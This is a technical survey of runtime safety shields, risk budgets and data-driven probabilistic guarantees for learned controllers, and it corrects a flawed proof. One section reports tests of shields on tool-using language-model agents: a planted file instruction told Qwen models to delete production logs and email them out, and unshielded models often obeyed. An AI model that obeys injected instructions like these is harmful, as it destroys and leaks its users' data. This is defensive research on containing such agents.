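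Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combined system inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal, under assumptions that include a bound on how far the plant can move in one step. They also give probability bounds on how long the system takes to settle and how far it strays from the goal in a given period. The wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits along the way, so the guarantee would still hold if a robot arm hit an obstacle before reaching its target.

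### Libraries that need no override

The designer can also make run-time checks unnecessary by letting the network choose only among certified controllers. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), a network selects the feedback gains of a hovering quadcopter, which determine how strongly the quadcopter reacts to errors. The network selects the gains from a finite library and may switch to different ones at any decision.

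It is not enough for each controller in the library to be safe on its own. If each one has its own measure of distance from the target, a switch may occur at a state that is close by one measure and far by another, and repeated switching can carry the aircraft away. Tsai and colleagues therefore require all the controllers to share one Lyapunov function:

V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z is a list of 14 numbers, including the errors in position, velocity and acceleration, and P is a fixed matrix. The designer chooses a level ρ such that V doesn't rise above it under any of the controllers. Switching doesn't change V, because V depends only on the state. So if V starts at or below ρ, it stays there for any sequence of choices, including the random ones the network makes during training.

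The level ρ must be low enough that every state with V at or below ρ meets the error limits, and high enough that the controllers can handle the planned flight path. A library whose controllers share a function is harder to find than one in which each has its own, and the network can no longer propose an arbitrary input. In return, the designer needs no supervisor, separate fallback or limit on how often the network switches.

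The certificate covers only the error limits, and it assumes an accurate model and motors that stay within their range. Tsai and colleagues tested wind, model errors, sensor noise and delays in simulation, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also includes no random disturbance, so the same argument would not give a permanent guarantee for a plant with Gaussian noise.

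## Does checking each action keep the total risk within the limit?

A supervisor that applies the history-based rule at every step can still let the total probability of failure exceed the tolerance η. In the three-state machine, a supervisor with a tolerance of 1% can follow the rule exactly and allow a total risk of 3.3%. The first Safe-visor paper includes a theorem that the rule keeps the total within η, but the proof has a gap and the theorem is false as stated. A supervisor that keeps a different record of past risks does stay within the tolerance, and the proof of this is short.

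### The proof and its gap

The rule accepts an action only if a product of survival probabilities is at least 1 − η. At the last step, this product covers the whole run. The proof therefore has to derive a limit on the average over all runs from the limit on the product in each run.

This part of the argument is sound. Zhong and colleagues write the chance of survival as a nested sum with one layer per step, then replace each layer by its smallest possible value. A shorter proof deletes all failures from the model and scales up the remaining probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The true probability of a surviving run is its probability in this altered model times its product of survival probabilities. The chance of survival is therefore the average of these products over the altered model, so it is at least 1 − η if every product is.

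The next claim in the proof is that the supervisor keeps the product at or above 1 − η on all paths. But the rule restricts only the actions that the supervisor accepts. When the supervisor refuses a proposal, the fallback acts instead, and its action is not tested. From a poor state, that action may push the product below 1 − η.

A two-step system with a 1% tolerance is enough to show the problem. The only action available at the start cannot fail immediately, and it leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Even the fallback fails with probability 2% at A, but it never fails at B.

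- At the start, the action risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0 = 1%, so the supervisor accepts the action.
- At A, the supervisor refuses every proposal, and the fallback fails with probability 2%.
- At B, the product is still 1, because the first action could not fail at once. The supervisor accepts a proposal with a risk of 1%.

The total risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%. The runs that go to A contribute 1%, which is the whole tolerance, but a supervisor at B has no record of them and allows a 1% risk on the runs that reach B.

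Zhong and colleagues take the same step in the proofs in both their longer paper and the version for games, and no correction seems to have appeared since.

### How large the excess can be

The three-state machine gives a larger excess. Suppose the horizon is ten steps, the tolerance is 1%, the machine starts in the middle, and the learned controller always proposes the fast action. This action has a risk of 0.93% with ten steps left and a lower risk with fewer steps left. The fast action can take the machine to the edge but cannot make it fail immediately, so the product stays at 1 while the machine is in the middle. The supervisor therefore accepts every fast action until the machine first reaches the edge.

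About 61% of runs reach the edge early enough to fail there. The fallback is in control from then on, with a 5% to 5.6% risk of failure, depending on the time left. The total risk is 3.3%, compared with 0.47% for the fallback alone. With a horizon of four steps, the total risk is 1.4%, which is already above the tolerance.

In other systems, there is no useful bound on how far the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose reaching the edge always led to failure, the fast action had a 1% chance of reaching it, and the gentle action had none. The supervisor would accept the fast action every time, and 32% of runs would fail within 40 steps.

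In both versions of the machine, the edge is a safe state where even the fallback's risk exceeds the tolerance. In the first Safe-visor paper, Zhong and colleagues rule out such states by their choice of horizon. The theorem still fails under this condition, though the total risk exceeds the limit by less. Suppose the only action at the start has a 0.5% chance of failing immediately and otherwise leads to A or B with equal probability. At A, the fallback has a 1% chance of failing and otherwise moves to B, where it never fails.

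The first action has a risk of 0.5% + 0.4975 × 1% = 0.9975%, so it passes. At B the product is 0.995, and an action with a risk of 0.5% also passes, because 0.995 × 0.995 is just above 0.99. The total risk is 0.5% + 0.4975 × 1% + 0.4975 × 0.5%, or about 1.25%.

With this condition, however, the total risk stays below 2η. An accepted action never takes the product below 1 − η. Only a fallback step can do that, and once one does, the supervisor rejects all later proposals and the fallback keeps control until the end of the run. Every run therefore has a first part in which the product stays at or above 1 − η. If a second part follows, the fallback survives it with probability at least 1 − η. The overall chance of survival is therefore at least (1 − η)², so the total risk is at most 2η − η².

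For the grid model of the heated room, this gives a proven limit of 1.99% instead of 1%, although the simulated failure rate was within the original tolerance. A designer who wants to keep the history-based rule could halve the tolerance in both the test and the choice of horizon.

This repair does not work in every later example. In the version for games, Zhong and colleagues require only that the fallback, acting alone, can meet the tolerance. Their quadrotor model includes states from which it cannot recover. For example, if the quadrotor is 0.49 metres from the vehicle along one axis and moving away at 0.4 metres per second, it will almost certainly be beyond the 0.5-metre limit at the next step, even with full braking.

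### A risk account

A rule that works has to record the risk an action creates in all the runs it could lead to, including those in which it turns out well. The supervisor can do this with a single number. It starts an account at

η − V*(x₀, H)

which is the part of the tolerance that the fallback does not need for itself. When it accepts an action u in state x with n steps left, it deducts the charge

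q(x, u, n) − V*(x, n)

The added risk of an action u is the amount by which u is riskier than the safest action. The supervisor refuses any action whose added risk is larger than the remaining risk allowance. The fallback's actions have no added risk, because they are the safest by definition.

To prove that the total risk stays within η, follow the least risk V*(x(k), H − k) as a run proceeds. It starts at V*(x₀, H). By the end of the horizon, it is 1 if the run has failed and 0 if it has not, so its average final value is the probability of failure. If the controller takes action u, the expected value of the least risk at the next step is q(x, u, n), again by definition. Each step therefore raises the expected value by exactly the charge for that step. Adding up the steps gives

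P(failure) = V*(x₀, H) + E[sum of all charges]

The charges in every run add up to at most η − V*(x₀, H), so the average total across runs is also at most η − V*(x₀, H), and the probability of failure is at most η.

The identity holds for any controller, including one with memory or randomness, as long as the model gives the correct probabilities for the next state. The supervisor's check doesn't require information about what the network would have proposed in other runs. The proof also covers the steps where the fallback acts, because the account sets aside the fallback's risk at the beginning.

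In the example with the 1.5% total, the least risk at the start is 1%, so the account starts at zero. The first action takes nothing from it because there is no alternative. At B, the supervisor refuses the action that has a 1% risk, and the total is exactly 1%. In the example with the 1.25% total, the account starts at 0.0025%, and the supervisor refuses the action that has a 0.5% risk.

For three steps of the three-state machine with a tolerance of 1%, the account starts at 0.01 − 0.00102 = 0.00898. A fast action at the first step uses 0.0057 − 0.00102 = 0.00468, which leaves 0.0043. If the machine is still in the middle state, a second fast action would use 0.005 − 0.0005 = 0.0045, which is more than what is left, so the supervisor blocks it.

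This refusal is unnecessary, because the total risk would be only 0.975% if the supervisor accepted both fast actions. The second charge would arise only in the 90% of runs that are still in the middle, so it would add 0.405 percentage points on average. The account requires the charges to stay within the limit in every run, which is stricter than necessary for the proof.

The account is also more lenient than the history-based rule in one respect. The history-based rule bars the learned controller once the machine has visited the edge, but a visit does not change the account. If an action accepted by the supervisor led there, the supervisor already counted that risk when it accepted the action. If the fallback's gentle action led there, the risk was included in the amount set aside at the start.

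The proof also works with an upper bound in place of the exact least risk, as long as the expected value of the bound does not rise when the fallback acts. With a barrier function, the bound is B(x) + c·n, and the charge becomes

E[B(x′) | x, u] − B(x) − c

or zero if this is negative. In the heated room with the tenth-power barrier, a run that starts at 20 °C has an account of 0.61%. Leaving the heater off for one step at 20.2 °C costs 0.23%, so the account can cover two such steps but not three.

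If an opponent chooses the disturbance, the supervisor can test each proposed action against the worst disturbance but count only the risk from the disturbance it later observes toward the limit. A harmless driver would then use up less of the quadrotor's allowed risk.

### Fixed shares and remaining budgets

A simpler approach is to divide the tolerance among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method for shielding systems that learn by trial and error, gives each step a share of the tolerance, and the shares must add up to no more than the total. The shield accepts an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the fallback is below that step's share. Runs of a known length can use equal shares, but for runs without a fixed end the shares have to shrink. With a tolerance of 1%, the paper's example series gives 0.61% to the first step, 0.15% to the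 second and 0.006% to the tenth.

The theorem requires the fallback alone to meet the tolerance from every starting state, and concludes that the shielded system then meets it too. But the steps' shares can add up to the whole tolerance, which leaves nothing for the fallback's own risk. Suppose the tolerance is 1% over two steps, and each step gets a share of 0.5%. From the start, even the fallback fails with probability 0.9%, so the shield refuses the first proposal and uses the fallback. If the run survives, it reaches a state where the fallback never fails, and there the shield accepts an action with a risk of 0.4%. The total risk is 0.9% + 0.991 × 0.4%, or about 1.3%, which exceeds the tolerance.

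An action's charge never exceeds its risk, so the identity for the risk account implies that the total risk is at most the fallback's initial risk, V*(x₀, H), plus the sum of the shares. This bound could be nearly twice the tolerance η. Limiting the sum of the shares to η − V*(x₀, H) instead keeps the total within η.

Goodall and Belardinelli say equal shares are typically too conservative and suggest tracking the remaining budget instead. They warn that deducting an action's entire future risk at every step would count the same risk more than once. They instead propose deducting only the risk of failing immediately, then adjusting the remainder to account for the run having survived.

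As described, this is another form of the history-based rule and has the same weakness. In the three-state machine, a fast action from the middle never causes an immediate failure, so it never reduces the budget. The shield would accept all ten fast actions in a row, with a total risk of 3.3%. The risk account avoids double counting differently, by deducting the action's entire future risk minus the least risk, which the supervisor has already set aside.

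### Budgets that depend on the next state

The account is too strict because every run gets the same balance after an accepted action, whether or not the learned controller can use it. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) store a budget in the state and let it depend on the next state. This budget, which they call a "safety level", is an upper limit on the probability of failure from the current state onwards, and it starts at the tolerance.

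With each action, the learner also chooses a level for every possible next state. Its choice has to meet two conditions:

- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No next state gets a level below its least risk.

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of steps left. The claim is that the risk is at most the current level. With no steps left, this is true because an unsafe state has a least risk of 1, so its level must be 1. If the claim holds for n steps, the risk over n+1 steps is at most the average of the next levels, which is at most the current level. The total risk from the start is therefore within the tolerance, however the learner chooses its actions and levels.

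In the three-state machine with three steps left, the level starts at 1%. After a fast action, the level at the edge must be at least 5.25%. The machine goes there with probability 0.1, so the edge accounts for 0.525 percentage points of the 1% average. The remaining 0.475 points go to the middle, which the machine reaches with probability 0.9, so the level there can be 0.475% / 0.9 = 0.528%. A second fast action has a risk of 0.5%, which is below that level, so the shield permits it.

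The risk account is a special case that gives each next state its least risk plus the same balance. Part of the tolerance then goes to the edge, where the machine has only one action. The table compares the rules at a tolerance of 1% for a learned controller that always proposes the fast action. The counts are for runs that never leave the middle, and the last row assumes that the edge always gets the lowest permitted level.

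| Rule | Fast actions accepted in 3 steps | Total risk | Fast actions accepted in 10 steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0 | 0.10% | 0 | 0.47% |
| History-based rule | 3 | 0.98% | 10 | 3.32% |
| Equal shares | 1 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.47% |
| Risk account | 2 | 0.57% | 2 | 0.93% |
| Level for each next state | 3 | 0.98% | 2 | 0.93% |

All the rules accept the fast action at the last step, when it is harmless. Over ten steps, choosing levels for each next state gives no advantage in this example, because the fallback needs nearly half the tolerance, which leaves too little for a second risky action.

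The three-state machine would eventually fail in a run without a time limit, so the calculation above treats the number of steps left as part of the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed their shield for runs without a limit. In such runs, the usual recursion approaches the least risk from below, so stopping it early gives values that are too low to guarantee safety. They therefore use interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound. They applied it to a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states, after leaving the coins out of the safety model because coins do not affect whether a ghost catches the player.

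They also prove that, if the least risks are exact, the best controller the shield permits earns as much reward as the best controller that meets the tolerance. In practice, however, the learner has to choose many more numbers at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with their own in four small test environments, and theirs earned more reward in all four. They attribute this to the other method's larger set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

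A black-box controller only proposes inputs, so the supervisor cannot get levels from it. The designer can fix a rule for dividing the budget, such as giving the lowest permitted level to states where the fallback will probably have to act anyway. The guarantee holds for any division that meets the two conditions, so a poor choice among them only causes unnecessary refusals.

Both the account and the safety levels require the transition probabilities, or at least reliable bounds on the risks. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state without using a model of the system. Its shield uses a critic, trained from experience, to estimate the future cost of each action. The shield limits the expected cost, and the paper proves a limit for the training period that depends on how accurate the backup controller's critic is.

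## What can be guaranteed when the system's model has to be learned from data?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the designer knows the plant's equation and the distribution of its noise. In practice, someone has to measure how fast a room loses heat and how much its temperature varies between readings, and a limited set of measurements can be unrepresentative. A guarantee computed from data therefore involves both the probability of failure within the horizon and the probability, δ, that the data were unrepresentative and the calculated bound on the failure probability is wrong. The confidence in the bound is 1 − δ.

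Suppose a designer reports a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). If many designers collected their own data and used the same method, at least 95% of them would get a valid limit. The noise is new in every run, but the data are collected only once, so a wrong limit is wrong for every run that relies on it. Counting both the 5% chance of a wrong limit and the 1% risk from noise, the chance of failure in a single run is at most about 6%. To keep this total near 1%, the designer needs a confidence of about 99.9%. This is usually practical, because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

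### Counting runs without a failure

The simplest method is to run the complete system n times and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is less than 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about e⁻³, or 0.05. So if none of the n runs fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

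Certifying a safety probability of 99.9% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is 750 days of testing for the heated room at six hours per run. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% takes about 6,900 such runs. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.10% to 0.16%.

This method needs no model and works for a plant of any complexity. But the limit applies only to the exact combination of network, supervisor and fallback in the test, and the count restarts from zero after any retraining. To get a limit that holds whatever the network proposes, the designer has to use the data to learn about the plant itself.

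### Uncertainty sets around estimated probabilities

If the plant has finitely many states, the designer can estimate each transition probability from counts and add a margin for error. Suppose the three-state machine went from the middle to the edge in 10 of 1,000 gentle actions, and failed in 5 of 100 steps from the edge. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to get a confidence interval from counts, gives 0.5% to 1.8% for the first probability and 1.6% to 11.3% for the second. The recursion for interval models then uses the worst value in each interval. The resulting upper limit on the risk over two steps from the middle is 0.21%, about four times the 0.05% from the raw estimates. Each interval has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. A model with thousands of transitions needs much higher confidence in each interval to keep the same overall confidence.

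In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build shields from such intervals and prove the shields sound for the unknown system. They note that the intervals alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. If none of 1,000 gentle actions made the machine fail directly, the 3/n rule still allows a direct failure probability of up to 0.3% per step, which is more than the total two-step risk above. The designer therefore has to know from another source which transitions are possible.

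*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a set of records that the learner cannot add to. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses learned intervals, but to keep the computation manageable it ignores the risk that earlier actions have already created. The system can therefore reach a state where no action is safe enough, and there the shield allows any action close to the safest one. This is the accumulation problem of the previous section. More data would narrow the intervals, but the problem would remain even if they had no width, because it comes from the rule the shield uses to accept actions.

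### Sampling the disturbances

Sometimes the designer knows the plant's equation but not the distribution of its noise. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, handle this case with the scenario approach, which replaces all possible disturbances with a finite sample of them. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with a confidence level.)

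They search for a function h that resembles a barrier function turned upside down. It must be zero or negative outside the safe set, and under every sampled disturbance its next value must be at least 0.99 times its present value. The states where h is positive form the certified region. None of the sampled disturbances can push the plant out of this region, but a new one might. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of that is at most ε from every state in the region, provided that the number of samples is at least

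M = (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of coefficients in h. More coefficients require more samples because a more flexible function can fit the sampled disturbances without holding for the rest.

If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the plant stays in the region for K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The table applies the formulas to a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, at 99.9% confidence.

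| ε | Samples needed | Certified safety over 5 steps | Certified safety over 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,400 | 95.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 44,000 | 99.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.0001 | 438,000 | 99.95% | 94.2% |
| 0.0000017 | 26 million | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Each sample also adds a constraint to the optimisation problem. In one two-variable test, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.01 increased the total time from 3.5 seconds to nearly eight minutes. The certified region covered 65% of the safe set. A method that had to withstand every possible disturbance covered at most 45%, although its guarantee had no time limit.

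The scenario approach is still strict, because h must tolerate even the rarest disturbance in the sample. For a model of a jet engine, Wu and colleagues found no certified region for any ε up to 0.99. They also tried a condition on the average over the samples, as in an ordinary stochastic barrier function, which gave useful bounds for the engine, but only for one step. The confidence level in that version applies to each state separately. Data that are representative for one state may be misleading at another, and the states a run will visit aren't known in advance. Wu and colleagues note that several earlier data-driven barrier methods need further justification at a similar point.

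The decline over long horizons can be avoided if the plant has a region that it cannot leave once it enters. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) first computes such a region from the equation and the known limits of the disturbances. It then uses samples only to bound the risk that the plant becomes unsafe before reaching the region, so K counts the steps until the plant arrives. In the paper's first example, with ε = 0.03, the certified probability of staying safe forever from one starting point is 94.1%, while the finite-horizon bound falls to about 5% after 100 steps. The region that the plant cannot leave makes up only 10% of the safe set, and 43% of the safe set has a certified probability of at least 80%.

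The heated room has no such region, and they also prove that a plant without one has no chance of staying safe forever if every disturbance within the limits can occur.

### Calibrating a prediction or a decision

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a designer sorts the errors from a program's 99 past predictions by size. If the next case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the 100 cases are equally likely to come in any order, the probability that its error exceeds the 95th smallest is at most 5%. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the bound is then too large to be useful.

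*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and Wu, 2026) puts conformal intervals around the predicted behaviour of an unknown system at each time step, then checks whether the system stays safe for every outcome within the intervals. The paper also presents a training method that searches for controllers that pass this check over longer horizons, and tests it in seven settings, including lane following and drone control.

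Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, calibrate the decision whether to use a trained controller at all. They count a controller as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from a specified set of operating conditions. A neural network looks at the results of simulated stress tests and gives each controller a risk score between 0 and 1. The calibration then has three steps:

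1. For each of 500 other controllers, the program calculates how far the score fell short. The shortfall is 1 minus the score for an unsafe controller, and 0 for a safe one.
2. It sorts the shortfalls and takes the 451st smallest as a correction.
3. It approves a new controller if the score plus the correction is at most 0.05, and rejects it if the score alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

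An unsafe controller that passed would have a shortfall of at least 0.95, far above the correction. By exchangeability, the probability of a shortfall above the correction is at most 10%. So the probability that a new controller is unsafe and still passes is also at most 10%.

This guarantee does not limit the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. If the program approved only a fifth of all controllers, half of those could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the share was 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The program reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers. The guarantee also requires the new controller to come from the same source as the 500. An operator who trains fifty controllers and submits only the most promising one breaks this condition.

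### Risk predictors without a certificate

A supervisor can also use a learned estimate of risk without proof that the estimate is right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several neural networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure over the next H steps. The shield relies mainly on the more pessimistic predictions and makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted safety from falling too fast.

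In simulation, the shielded robot completed more runs than one without a shield or one with a neural barrier function. It did so with noisy actions and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground, although the predictors were trained on flat ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the predictions were harder to learn and the shield became too cautious.

However, the shield allows a larger violation of its safety condition when the networks disagree. This may be sensible for a robot that has to keep moving, but a guarantee would require the shield to be stricter in that case, because disagreement suggests that the predictions may be wrong.

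*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns the plant's behaviour instead of its risk. Five networks each predict a range of future states, and the program adjusts the proposed action until all five ranges stay within the limits. The networks start with 8,000 samples from a safe but weak controller, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 readings per second. The method caused far fewer violations during training than most alternatives. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten, to zero for a pendulum and nearly zero for a drone.

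Their safety argument assumes that the networks' predictions capture the plant's real behavior, which they call a very strong assumption. The program also needs to find a suitable plan at nearly every step. In the worst case, for a robot arm, it found none in about 39% of steps. A designer who wants a certificate for such a system can still count complete runs and apply the 3/n rule, but the result will cover only the tested controller.

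### Certifying tool-using AI agents from their logs

An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for instance to read, write or send files. Some calls, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, cannot be undone. The model is a black box, and its operator may replace it every few months. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat the model as the learned controller and the software around it as the plant. The fallback is a single action, HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

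The agent's full history contains every prompt, call and reply, so it has no fixed size. Baheri and Wei reduce it to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. In their file-system example, the questions are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has already made a destructive call. Each combination of answers is one state. The method assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the type of call, not on the rest of the history or which model made the call.

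A shield lists the permitted types of call for each state, always including HALT. The program bounds the risk with a recursion that takes the maximum over the permitted calls:

V(s, n+1) = max over permitted a of max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′, n)

C(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities consistent with the logs. The maximum over calls gives the risk of the most dangerous controller that the shield allows. As with the least risk, the result is the same whether or not the controller uses memory or random choices. The bound therefore covers every model behind the shield, and an operator can replace the model without recalculating the bound.

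This shield doesn't have to record risks already taken, because the calls it permits are safe enough in any order. But this also means it can't allow an action just once or twice. In the three-state machine, constant use of the fast action in the middle state leads to a 3.3% risk over ten steps. With a 1% tolerance, the shield would have to ban that action there for all or part of the run, while the risk account would not.

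The set C(s, a) contains all distributions whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where n is the number of observations, k is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of state–action pairs. The worst distribution moves up to β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous outcomes. For example, with 1,000 observations, two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, it can move 6.4 percentage points. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 4.1 million observations, because β shrinks only with the square root of n. The method is therefore better suited to harm that a shield can block almost completely than to a small risk attached to every useful action.

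Logs also pose a statistical problem because the number of observations can depend on their outcomes. For example, an agent may stop using a tool after it fails. Baheri and Wei choose a number of observations, n, for each pair before looking at the logs, and use exactly the first n. If a pair has fewer, the program assumes that the call could lead to any outcome on the designer's list, with any probability. The shield can prevent an accident that doesn't appear in the logs, but the list must include every possible outcome.

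To build the shield, the program starts by permitting everything. It then removes one call at a time, preferring removals that lower the risk most and interfere least with the task, until the bound is within the tolerance.

#### Tests on a grid

The first test uses a 7-by-7 grid with a nine-cell unsafe block in the centre. The agent has 16 steps to cross from one corner to the other, and 16% of its moves slip. From 12,000 logged runs, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%, within the 10% tolerance. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 40,000 runs, an adversary that chose the most harmful permitted moves reached the unsafe block 1.0% of the time. With ten times as many logged runs, the certified risk for the same shield fell to 2.3%.

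Baheri and Wei then tested the confidence level by repeating the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk was within the certified limit every time. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate of invalid certificates below about 3% for each size, which is consistent with the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

The drawback is that the shield blocked 50.5% of the available state–action pairs. Blocking half as many would have been enough if the method could have used the surplus observations.

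#### Tests with language models

In the file-system test, the agent has to change a file in a protected directory after getting confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Another shield, which blocked any call with fewer than ten observations, was safe but forbade 80.2% of the pairs. The shield with uncertainty sets was equally safe and forbade 4.2%.

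The same shield then supervised the scripted agent and small open-weights models from the Qwen2.5 family. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the shield blocked a call, the model could retry a limited number of times. The table gives results for five of the seven controllers. The temperature controls how random a model's choices are.

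| Controller | Unsafe runs without shield | Unsafe runs with shield | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

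None of the seven controllers caused harm in 150 runs each behind the shield. At 95% confidence, each controller's failure rate is therefore below 2%, and their average rate, based on all 1,050 runs, is below 0.29%. These bounds come from counting runs and are separate from the certificate.

Without the shield, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 attacks on the largest model at temperature 0. The shield stopped them all by blocking one deletion in each. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the shield. It tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call, the model asked. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

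The theorem still applies to much stronger models, as long as the questions capture everything relevant to safety. But a stronger model is more likely to use a permitted tool in a way the designer did not foresee, and the certificate would not cover the consequences.

### What invalidates these guarantees

All these guarantees assume that the plant in operation behaves like the one that produced the data. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when operating conditions differed by 10% from the specified ones, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration with recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai adjust the supervisor's threshold during operation, according to the errors in its recent predictions (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, 2026).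 In simulations, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But they call the guarantee soft, and the supervisor has to make some errors before the threshold can adjust to them.

If the change has a known limit, the designer can allow for it in advance. Suppose the new transition probabilities for each state and action differ from the old ones by at most d in total. Enlarging every uncertainty set by d keeps the certificate valid and adds at most H·d/2 to the bound over H steps. With ten steps and d = 0.002, the bound rises by at most one percentage point.

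Dependent noise causes problems both in the data and in operation. If a drone records a thousand disturbances during a few long gusts, they contain far less information than a thousand independent ones. In operation, a gust that has pushed the drone towards a limit is likely to continue, so the risk at the next step can exceed ε and the formula (1 − ε)^K fails. One remedy is to include the wind in the state. Another is to calibrate on blocks of consecutive data instead of single readings, which reduced the share of unsafe approvals from 8.2% to 6.1% in Jang and colleagues' tests with correlated data.

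Wrong measurements are dangerous because the supervisor looks up the risk for the measured state, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room shows 20.18 °C when the true temperature is 20.08 °C. If the heater stays off, the chance of dropping below 19 °C by the next reading is about 0.10%, nearly six times what the supervisor calculates. If the error has a known limit, the supervisor can use the highest risk among all the temperatures consistent with the reading. If not, the designer can model the sensor as well and have the supervisor track the probability of each possible state, but this makes the calculation much larger. Jang and colleagues include sensor noise in their stress tests, but the tests cover only the amounts of noise they specify. More data from a biased thermometer does not help, because some runs are recorded with the wrong outcome, and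 checking the records requires a second instrument.

A state description may also leave out something that affects the next step. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state depends on the previous one once the present state and action are known. In the file-system example, none of the 15 state–action pairs with enough data showed such a dependence. When they removed the question about confirmation, four of seven pairs did.

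The test can reveal a missing question, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is complete. It covers only situations in the logs, and it can miss an influence from further back. If the designer adds a question in response, the certificate should come from new logs, because the old ones have already influenced the choice of states.

The designer can instead enlarge the uncertainty sets to allow for some dependence on the past, which adds the same H·d/2 to the bound. It is difficult to show that d is small enough. In the file-system example, the largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured was 0.08, less than random variation alone could produce. Allowing for a difference that large over ten steps would add 40 percentage points to the bound, but the entire tolerance was 5%.

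## What safety levels have been certified, and how much control does the learned controller keep?

Zhong and colleagues have tested the Safe-visor architecture at required safety levels from 90% to 99.95%, over periods from a few steps to nearly fourteen hours. The supervisor accepted between 2.5% and 93% of the unverified controller's proposals. The lowest figure comes from the only hardware test, in which the fallback controlled almost all of the flight.

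In the table of main results, "Required" is the safety level the designers asked for. The proofs don't fully support that level because of the flaw in the history-based rule. The quadrotor has two acceptance rates because it has separate supervisors for the east and north axes.

| System | Unverified controller | Required | Period | Runs | Safe without supervisor | Safe with supervisor | Acceptance rate |
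|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | Heater always off | 99% | 6 hours | 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.02% | 19.12% |
| Traffic light | Alternates green and red | 99.95% | 13.64 hours | 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.958% | 8.51% |
| DC motor | Trained network | 99.9% | 7 minutes | 100,000 | 0% | 100% | 84.73% |
| Quadrotor, simulated | Random | 99% | 1 minute | 100,000 | 0% | 100% | 70.51%, 70.03% |
| Quadrotor, simulated | Trained network | 99% | 1 minute | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 92.75%, 92.40% |
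| Quadrotor, real | Trained network | 99% | 1 minute | apparently 1 | 0% | 100% | 2.50%, 8.00% |
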